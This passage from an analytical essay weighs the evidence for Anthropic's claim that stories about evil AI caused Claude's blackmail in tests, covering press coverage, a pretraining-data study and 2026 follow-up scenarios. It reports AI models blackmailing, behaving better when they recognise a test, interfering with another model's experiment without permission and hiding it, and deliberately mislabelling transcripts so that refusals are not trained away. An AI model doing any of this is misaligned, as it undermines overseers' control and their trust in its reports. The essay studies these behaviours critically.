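Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts as it expects an AI in such a story to act. They write that it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction. In one of the 2025 tests, Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was a test. Their suggestion could still be right, because a character in a story would also treat its situation as real.

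An inexpensive experiment could help separate these explanations. The team could give the same emails to the lightly fine-tuned base model, but make Alex a human employee who is about to be dismissed. Stories about AI would be a poor explanation if the model wrote blackmail messages just as often when Alex was human, and a better one if it wrote them much less often.

### How the press reported it

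Anthropic's statement on X said "we believe", but it didn't mention the gap in safety training or that the role of science fiction was an inference. Several headlines then dropped the "believe", including that of Leistner's Euronews article, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026), though the article quotes the company's more cautious wording further down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) says that the company had "traced" the behaviour to science fiction, and calls that account true, though perhaps incomplete. It also describes the remedy as fiction in which AI characters resist the same kinds of pressure as in the test, but the stories were not about such situations, and the most efficient remedy contained no fiction.

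Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) was more careful, reporting what the company "says it thinks". *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Anthropic's statement and draws a different unsupported conclusion, that the social return to a positive view of the world has never been higher. Even if stories about evil AI did cause the blackmail, that would not show that more cheerful writing in general would make models safer.

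The blog post *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* objects that the research is only vaguely related to the company's claim. "Hyperstition" is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it into existence. The post is right about the statement on X, but it gives too little weight to the baseline model's high blackmail rate and the effect of the positive stories. These two results make it reasonable to suspect that text about AI was a cause of the blackmail, and a developer could sensibly act on that suspicion, but confirming it would take an experiment on the text itself.

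### Removing text about AI from pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining*, the study in which adding text about well-behaved AI greatly reduced misalignment, also tested removing text about AI. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of selected material. For one model, they filtered out documents that mentioned AI companies, technical AI terms or fictional machines such as Skynet, and documents that combined words such as "robot" and "kills". They replaced these with repeats of the remaining text to keep the total amount the same.

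For other models, the team kept the original text and added synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the data when the team added them throughout training. In another version, the team added a smaller amount during the last billion tokens.

They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. One question is whether an AI system would secretly make its successor loyal to its own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The last column gives the rate after every model went through the same SFT and DPO, with a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

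| Pretraining data | Covered questions | Other questions | Covered questions, after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Text about AI removed, well-behaved AI added throughout | 4% | 4% | 7% |

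Removing text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned answers on the covered questions by 14 points, which is direct evidence that such text contributed to them. But about two-thirds of the misaligned answers remained, so most did not depend on that text. After SFT and DPO, the difference was only about six points.

Even the 14 points may not all be due to stories about evil AI. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including neutral news and technical writing, and the researchers trained no comparison model with an equal share of random documents removed. The unfiltered model was also the most likely to pick an option because of its position. Since the researchers averaged over both orders of the options, this bias pulls a model's score towards 50% and could explain some of the gap.

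Adding text about badly behaved AI at the end of pretraining raised the rate at which the models chose misaligned actions to 74%, and the effect was still visible after SFT and DPO. This is the best evidence in either study that training on text about misaligned AI can make a model misaligned. But the researchers wrote the documents to match the test questions, and many took the form of articles or research papers. Ordinary science fiction might have a much weaker effect.

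After SFT and DPO, the model trained with the same kind of text throughout chose the misaligned option 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the evil AI explanation. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct in later training, as other researchers had found with toxic text. So even if stories about evil AI contribute to misalignment in a base model, removing them will not necessarily make the finished model safer.

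The last row of the table allows the comparison used in the combined design. Adding text about well-behaved AI lowered the rate by about 36 points when the original text about AI was kept and by about 27 points when it was filtered out. So about three-quarters of the benefit did not depend on the removed text. Anthropic's positive stories could likewise have reduced blackmail without counteracting any stories about evil AI.

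Positive fiction was also much less effective here than documents about specific high-stakes choices. The researchers tried public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion, but these did little to improve the answers. The researchers suggest that long stories contain too little about how an AI should behave, or that a small model cannot apply the lesson to such different situations. Anthropic's better results may come from larger models, different stories or a different test.

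These models were too small to carry out a blackmail plan with tools, and the team trained only one model of each kind. The study therefore cannot show what caused Claude's behaviour, but a similar one could. Anthropic could train models large enough to attempt blackmail, removing stories about hostile AI from one model's training data, an equal amount of text about human blackmail and thrillers from another's, and random text from a third's. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* cost about $35,000 to train, and larger ones would cost much more.

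### New scenarios in summer 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in newer models. They also report that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate on the original blackmail test rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising a test. The model's low rate apparently depended partly on noticing that the situation was a test.

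In one new scenario, a model working at an AI company objects to an experiment on another model. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 runs and Opus 4.8 in five, but no Claude model hid its interference.

Claude models did worse when asked to label whether another model had followed its instructions. In each transcript, the other model had refused, for ethical reasons, to help with surveillance or with an experiment meant to distress AI systems, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when told that developers would use the "non-compliant" label to train such refusals away, and 3.3% of the time when told that they would use the opposite label to do so. The transcripts and the correct answer were the same in both cases, so the stated consequence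 must have caused most of the errors.

Lynch and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank models, because they searched for scenarios that would produce failures and tailored some to particular models. They also did not test where the behaviours came from. Claude's written reasoning often justified the false labels as a way of protecting refusals it considered right, so stories about selfish machines are not an obvious source for them. Training Claude to reason about ethics may have contributed. To find out, Anthropic would have to give the same labelling task to versions of Claude trained with and without that training data.
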